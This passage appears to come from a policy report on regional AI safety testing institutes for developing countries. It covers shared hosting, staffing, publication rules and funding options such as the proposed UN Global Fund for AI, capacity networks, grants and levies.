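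The fellowships address the shortage of skilled staff, which money alone can't quickly fix. An engineer who spends a year at the British institute could go home and train a regional team. Some fellows will prefer to stay in London, so a fellowship would work best if the fellow had a job with decent pay to return to. A regional institute could offer such a job more easily than most national governments could, because regional organisations usually have their own pay scales.

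A shared institute may, however, hire the few specialists its members already have. Kenya's team, for example, appears to have four people, and losing two of them to an African institute would weaken the team much more than it would strengthen the institute. The institute could reduce these losses by employing people who stay in Nairobi, Dakar or Accra and spend part of their time on their own country's tests.

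### How long a shared medicines regulator took

The African Medicines Agency gives some idea of how long a continental institute might take to set up. The agency is meant to coordinate national regulators and help assess medicines that many countries need. African Union leaders adopted its treaty in February 2019. The treaty needed 15 ratifications and came into force in November 2021. The African Union chose Rwanda as the host in 2022, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025.

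Getting from an agreed text to a head of staff thus took more than six years. An AI safety institute that took as long and appointed its director in late 2026 would have needed a treaty signed about two years before ChatGPT came out, and its founders would probably have had to rewrite its mandate by the time it opened.

Only about half of the African Union's members had ratified the treaty by 2025, but an AI institute could still work with partial membership. In the invented example, each country would pay $600,000 if 15 joined and about $450,000 if all 55 did, so the institute could open with 15 members and let the others join later. The absence of a large country would be a bigger problem, especially if the plan counted on it to pay an above-average share.

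Members are supposed to contribute to the medicines agency's budget, but it has relied heavily on outside money from the beginning. In 2024 the European Commission, the Gates Foundation and others promised more than €100 million over five years for the agency and for other work on medicines regulation in Africa. A donor can pay for an institute's first years while its members get used to paying dues, but if they never start paying, the donor effectively decides whether the institute survives.

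Medicines are in some ways easier to regulate jointly. Many African countries already had regulators, with trained staff and similar procedures. Companies need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, so they have a strong reason to submit their data and pay fees. An AI developer doesn't need a safety institute's permission to offer a chatbot in Ghana, and the institute would have nothing comparable to charge for.

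A testing institute needs no power over companies or member states, so governments could set one up through a simple agreement or a contract with a university, much faster than by treaty. ASEAN's declaration shows how quickly governments can make such an agreement. But a government can ignore a voluntary agreement as soon as its budget gets tight. A contract that committed each member to pay for three years and give a year's notice before leaving might be a good compromise.

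Africa also has a precedent for starting small. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing applications for new medicines together under the name ZaZiBoNa. Their regulators divided the work and shared the results, and each country still made its own decision. Four African governments could share AI testing in the same way and add a permanent office once they knew how much they used the arrangement.

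### Hosts, priorities and languages

The host of a regional institute gets skilled jobs, easy contact with the staff and some influence over what they notice. The host's laws also affect how the testers can store data and whether foreign engineers can get visas. Several countries may therefore want to host the institute, and the negotiations can take years. One country could also host the office and another the computers. ASEAN could end up doing this if the network used Singapore's platform, though two sites would cost somewhat more to run.

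Agreeing on what to test is harder. In an African institute, one government might want to know whether chatbots assist mobile-money fraud, while another might worry about AI-generated hate speech or bad advice to farmers. A majority vote could leave a small member paying every year for other members' priorities. If every member had to agree, the institute would tend to choose uncontroversial subjects.

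Under the invented budget, the members could get around this by choosing a few common tests together and paying for them from the shared $3 million. Each would spend its own $400,000 on whatever it wanted, as long as it used the common platform and methods. The tests would remain comparable, and every country would keep some control over test design.

Regional discussions can help identify the common tests. For Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, a report on 11 countries, AI Safety Asia held six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil-society groups to find priorities for the next five years. Online fraud looks like a good subject for a common ASEAN test, because three of the ten points in the Hanoi declaration mention scams, and scams often cross borders within the region. The first test could check whether popular chatbots help scammers write convincing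 messages in Thai, Vietnamese and Malay, perhaps using some of the fraud tasks that Kenya's institute has already written.

Working in several languages increases the cost of a regional institute, but a shared language can be a reason to form one. Suppose half of each country's $400,000 for local work goes on its main language, and three of the five countries have the same main language. Those three could pay for this part once instead of three times, saving $400,000 a year. This would cut the total cost from $5 million to $4.6 million and leave the institute some money for a reserve. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could share much of the work in Kiswahili, though they would still have to check local vocabulary and scams.

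This could make a group of countries with a common language more practical than a continental institute. Portuguese-speaking Angola and Mozambique might even find it useful to work with Brazil. Such groups would split the continent's bargaining power, so to negotiate with companies they would probably still need a forum like the one Segun and colleagues propose.

### When a finding embarrasses a member

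An institute shared by several governments will eventually find something that one of them wants to keep quiet. The decision to publish is easy when the problem is in a commercial product, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Lao, because every member has a reason to publish the result. It is harder when the weakness is in a ministry's benefits system or a state bank's fraud filter, since publication could help criminals and embarrass the minister.

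Surveillance is an even harder subject. Segun and colleagues describe how police in Uganda credited facial recognition cameras with helping them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists worried about the government's human rights record. The researchers want AI safety in Africa to start from human rights. A continental institute that followed their advice would have to examine such systems, even though the governments using them might be funding it.

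ASEAN usually makes decisions by consensus, which would let a single member block a report unless the network had its own rules on publication. Members may also be reluctant to tell one another about weaknesses in their own systems. Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in 2025, and neither would likely give the other a list of faults in its government software.

The founding agreement could deal with much of this before anyone has a stake in a particular report. For instance, it could give the director the final decision on publication. A government whose system had a flaw would get the full report and 30 days to fix the flaw, and the public would get a summary afterwards. A university or an independent foundation could employ the testers so that no minister could dismiss them. Some governments would refuse to join on these terms, but without such terms the institute's reports on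 public systems wouldn't be worth much.

### What small island states could gain

Very small countries cannot afford a national institute. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so an institute costing $3.4 million a year would cost $340 per inhabitant. Gill, the UN envoy, wants every country to have some basic safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI models. A small island state can realistically get that only through other countries.

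The partners in a regional institute could let a small state join for very little money. Once five countries are paying for a platform and a team, another member adds only the cost of its own work. If the state needed $100,000 a year for a few tests in its main language and an official who could interpret the results, it could pay only that, and the others would be no worse off. They might gain a little, since an extra vote helps in international negotiations.

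Africa's island states, such as Cabo Verde, Comoros and Seychelles, could join a continental institute. Timor-Leste is already part of ASEAN. Pacific countries could work together or ask Australia, which belongs to the international network, for access to its tests. A country with a handful of technical officials may benefit more from a number to call when an AI agent breaks into a government server than from a benchmark in the local language, so Encode's proposed emergency protocol would be especially useful to small states.

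The Pacific also has a shared institution that could house a small team. Twelve governments own the University of the South Pacific, which none of its smaller members could have built alone. But a dispute with the host country can disrupt a shared institution. Fiji, which has the main campus and was the largest government contributor, withheld its grant for several years during a quarrel over the university's management. In 2021 Fiji deported the vice-chancellor, who continued to run the university from other member countries. A new Fijian government resumed payments in 2023.

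The university survived because it also had tuition fees, other members and foreign donors. A testing institute with a dozen employees and no students would probably have closed within months. Small states that join such an institute should therefore ask for a reserve that covers at least a year of the host's contribution, and for copies of the test data and software to be kept on servers outside the host country.

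## International funds and networks for AI capacity

Sharing an institute lowers each country's costs, but the institute still needs money every year. The United Nations wants richer governments, foundations and technology companies to put $3 billion into a global fund for AI, and several new networks offer training, contacts and joint research. By late November 2026 the fund had no publicly named donors, and its backers had not reserved any of the proposed money for testing AI systems.

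### The Secretary-General's fund

In September 2024, an expert group advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global AI fund and a network for developing AI capacity, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. Governments then asked Guterres how such work could be funded voluntarily. He responded in a report to the UN General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

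Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Most countries in tier 0 lack a national AI strategy, specialists, and reliable electricity and internet connections. The fund would help them write a strategy, take part in international cooperation, and reach a minimum level of skills, computing, data and usable models. He estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. In tier 1, governments try out AI in fields such as health and farming. He gives no breakdown of the sum and doesn't say how many countries it would cover.

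In February 2026 he chose $3 billion, the top of the range. UN News (2026) quotes him as telling the AI summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue.

The first recipients would mostly be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, of which the UN counts 92. If they shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year, four times the budget of the lean institute imagined earlier. But that money would also have to pay for training, data and computing for the whole country. India, Kenya and Brazil belong to none of those three groups. Kenya might still qualify as a tier 1 country, while India and Brazil are probably too advanced for the first round.

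Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and development banks could lend alongside the fund. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $750 million a year this way, a quarter of the $3 billion, would take $1.5 trillion in annual transactions at the higher rate or $7.5 trillion at the lower one. He doesn't define which transactions are relevant, so it's hard to tell whether these totals are realistic.

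His precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Passengers in the countries that adopted it had to pay, whereas a technology company could stop its donations after a bad quarter.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other groups would guide the fund. Independent experts would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give small donors and civil society a say. Guterres wants the fund to publish its contributions and decisions, avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", and close once it has met its goals. He leaves open how many seats donors would have, which matters because a testing institute might have to ask a committee that includes AI companies for money to test those companies' products.

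### What donors have promised

The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the UN's work on this commitment, lists the first milestone, submitting the report, as complete. In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

The next opportunity for pledges was a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, that November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing declaration urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the declaration contains no firm financial commitments. It gives a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges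 for the fund but names no donors.

The UN already has a much smaller fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that nine governments and three philanthropic organisations committed a total of $8.6 million between the fund's launch in 2023 and March 2026. The proposed AI fund would be about 350 times as large. The existing fund covers several digital subjects, and under AI it is raising money for the UN's new scientific panel and for delegates from developing countries to attend the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Outside organisations can join its projects but have to bring their own money, so an AI safety institute could become a partner without receiving any funding.

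| Fund | Proposed | Pledged | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion in 2025, $3 billion in 2026 | No donors named by late November 2026 | Nothing, because the fund does not exist yet |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | – | $8.6 million by March 2026, for all its subjects | Some of the $8.6 million, total unclear |

The $60 billion African figure comes from a resolution at a 2025 summit on AI in Africa. Guterres calls such announcements promising but preliminary, and notes that several have no identified source of funding.

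Raising $3 billion in voluntary pledges may be hard, judging by climate finance. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, is well established and seeks at least $300 million a year, but it raised only about $50.2 million at the November 2026 climate conference. EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31, With No New Pledges* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and four other wealthy countries promised nothing new. A fund for AI might do better because companies have a commercial interest in new markets, but for the same reason they would favour spending on the use of AI over spending on addressing its faults.

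### The Geneva network

The capacity network is further along than the fund. Its founding members launched it as the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building on 5 July 2026, at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, it grew out of cooperation between Kenya, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority and a research centre on AI ethics in Riyadh. China's member is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, which describes itself as a co-developer of the network (*Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, 2026). By November the network had 27 centres in five regions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

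Kenya's member of the network is an AI centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), which Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, established in December 2025. The centre's head signed the cooperation agreement in Geneva for the university and Thigo's office. The university lists the network's main activities as training, education, responsible governance and model plans for national AI centres. Members also intend to cooperate on computing and datasets, and on collections of AI models and examples of their use.

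The network relies on in-kind contributions from universities, governments, companies and development agencies. A company might give computing credits, and a university might let foreign officials attend its courses. These contributions can be valuable, but an institute can't use them to pay an engineer's salary, and the giver largely decides what to offer. There is no public figure for the cost of the network's work. Mehdi Snene, who works on the programme at the UN, writes in *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026) that no single initiative could fill every gap in AI governance.

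The JKUAT centre could help Kenya's safety institute by training evaluators and giving them a place to work, or it could compete with the institute for staff. Both have links to Thigo's office, so he is well placed to prevent such competition.

### Training people to use AI or to test it

Little in the UN plans is about safety testing. Guterres' 2025 report discusses at some length how to evaluate projects and grant proposals, but not how to evaluate AI models. He does want regulators to know enough to write good laws, and he wants countries to experiment with AI safely. The computing and skills that the fund would pay for could also help testers. But a ministry that receives a general AI grant will probably spend it on a farming app or a training course before it hires someone to test chatbots for faults.

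The emphasis may be shifting toward safety testing and oversight. WAM reports that in Bridgetown, Guterres listed the capacity to test AI safety in local contexts among the things countries should strengthen. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* describes the proposed fund as support for the skills, resources and institutions needed to oversee AI, but this is the outlet's paraphrase, and no published budget supports it. The summit's most specific spending idea was shared regional pools of GPUs, although testers in poorer countries are often shorter of staff than of GPUs.

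Reserving some money for testing would cost the fund little. If it set aside 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million, it could pay for seven regional institutes for four years. This assumes each costs $5 million a year, like the five-country institute imagined earlier. After four years, the institutes would need a new source of money. The fund could instead invest the $150 million. At an assumed return of 4% after inflation, it would earn $6 million a year indefinitely, enough to run one such institute. One permanent institute may well be worth more than seven that are funded for only four years.

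### A research network that wants to test

The Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its founders also call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, does work much closer to that of a safety institute. Its five founding partners are Digital Futures Lab (an Indian research organisation), the responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch published a transcript of the launch in February 2026.

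Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil-society groups could partly make up for this because they work close to where people use AI and can notice risks that laboratory tests miss. The network plans to pool its members' knowledge, publish evidence and argue for their concerns in international meetings. It announced five projects for its first year:

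- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve a database of incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, starting with AI's effects on jobs;
- tests of whether AI tools give health workers what they need.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a fault that a health test might catch. When a pregnant woman's waters break, speakers of some local languages use an expression that literally means "thrown away water". A chatbot that translates it word for word could miss an emergency. The guidance for buyers could have an effect sooner than another benchmark, because a health ministry that knows of such a fault can refuse to buy the product until the supplier fixes it.

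The founding partners have their own staff, but the network itself appears to have no budget, permanent secretariat or test platform. The five projects have no public costing. Microsoft offered infrastructure investment and data at the launch, and it helped pay for ITS Rio's earlier proposal for a Brazilian institute. The network should therefore have written rules on company support before it tests a Microsoft product. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, argued that evaluation has to be continuous. She is right, but a network that works project by project will struggle to provide that.

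Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the IIT Madras centre, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, including ones in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate and focus on problems that take more than one country to solve. Kenya has perhaps four evaluators, too few to send one to every meeting.

### Carnegie's proposal for pooled financing

Developing countries could also finance more of the work themselves. In *South-South AI Collaboration*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sharma and Munga (2026) suggest that these countries cooperate through existing national programmes, set up working groups on specific problems and pool money for shared infrastructure. Each government would first commit money at home. Neighbours could then share computing, data and research, and development banks and other outside donors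 would support what the countries had already decided to do. Sharma and Munga mention the Africa AI Fund as a possible funding vehicle.

The paper doesn't estimate the proposal's cost or set contributions for individual countries, and it focuses mainly on building and using AI. Still, the past cases it describes are useful for anyone who wants to share a testing programme.

From the 1970s, and on a larger scale in the 2000s, Brazil's agricultural research agency EMBRAPA taught tropical farming methods in countries such as Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. The partners set up research centres, and productivity rose in some regions. But the methods came from the Brazilian savannah, and elsewhere they sometimes damaged soil or used too much water. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that needed less water. AI tests borrowed from another country would probably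 also fit local conditions poorly in some ways and need adapting, for example if Mozambique used a Brazilian test on fraud.

India's Pan-African e-Network connected African institutions with Indian universities and hospitals for teaching and telemedicine. It transferred some technology and strengthened technical ties, but its top-down structure led to bureaucracy, delays and confusion about responsibilities. A shared test platform could easily have the same problems if several governments ran it and no one was responsible for fixing it.

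South Africa's publicly funded computing centre, which serves researchers from across southern Africa, may be a better example to follow. So may LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model. More than 30 institutions contribute data to it, and they keep control of that data and license it for agreed uses. Test writers could adopt similar terms, letting other institutes use their tasks but forbidding developers to train on them. A model trained on the test questions will look safer than it is.

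South-South financing would make institutes less dependent on Western donors, but it would shift influence to large contributors such as India. India is unlikely to fund foreign testers at the moment because it has not yet staffed its own institute.

### Core grants, project grants and levies

A core grant pays for an organisation's general work, including salaries and rent, rather than for a specific project. AI companies could also pay through a compulsory levy or fees for particular audits.

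| Way of paying | Permanent staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Core grant | Good if it lasts at least five years | Good with several donors, weak with only one |
| Project grant | Poor, since jobs tend to end with the project | Donors influence the choice of subjects |
| Voluntary company contributions | Poor, since companies can stop at any time | Weak, especially if companies help to run the fund |
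| Fees for audits | Depends on demand | Weak if companies choose their auditors |
| Compulsory levy | Good, though income can fluctuate | Good if the law sets the amount and who receives it |

Donors have sensible reasons to prefer project grants. They have to explain to taxpayers or trustees what their money achieved, and a published benchmark is easier to show than five years of salaries. A new institute has no track record, so a small project lets a donor judge the team before giving more. India's slow start supports this caution. Donors may also worry that if they pay the salaries of public officials, the officials' own government never will.

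Guterres also argues for performance-based grants, which a fund pays out as the recipient reaches agreed targets. He expects them to reward results and encourage efficiency. His example is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. For the poorest countries, he recommends ordinary grants as well, because they allow long-term planning.

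Project grants, however, leave an institute short of money for its fixed costs. Suppose the team and platform cost $2 million a year and the institute can charge half of this to particular projects. The other $1 million has to come from the overheads that donors add to each grant. If donors allow 15% on top of a project's direct costs, the institute needs projects with direct costs of about $6.7 million a year to cover the gap. It would probably have to take on work it didn't want or let some of its engineers go.

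A September 2026 white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the office of Badr Jafar, the United Arab Emirates' envoy for business and philanthropy, argues for longer funding. It contrasts institutions that take a decade to build with grants that mostly last one to three years, according to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). An engineer running a platform on a two-year grant may start looking for another job after 18 months, just as she has learned to run it well. The white paper also recommends that philanthropists fund independent evaluation, among other things.

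Donors can give multi-year money and still insist on results. A foundation could promise core funding for five years, review the institute's work in the third year and give a year's notice before withdrawing. An institute paid per test will run many easy ones, so a better target would be to test any widely used new model in the country's main languages within a month of its release. The institute could only meet that target by keeping a team ready.

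Guterres also describes how donor countries make legally binding pledges of 10 to 20 years to the vaccine alliance Gavi. The World Bank sells bonds against these pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. Early spending makes sense for vaccines or a data centre. A testing institute needs about the same amount every year, so it would benefit from the binding pledges but not from the bonds.

A compulsory levy would probably protect an institute best, because companies couldn't withhold the money after the institute published an embarrassing report. But a small country that tried to tax a foreign chatbot might lose access to it or face threats from the company's government. A group of countries would be in a stronger position to impose a levy. So would the rich countries where the companies are based, but they would have to agree to share the proceeds.

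Levies can also raise less than expected. The Adaptation Fund originally got much of its income from a 2% share of the carbon credits issued under a UN scheme. When the price of the credits collapsed in the early 2010s, the fund had to rely on voluntary pledges. An institute funded by a levy should therefore save part of its income in good years or ask a government to guarantee a minimum.
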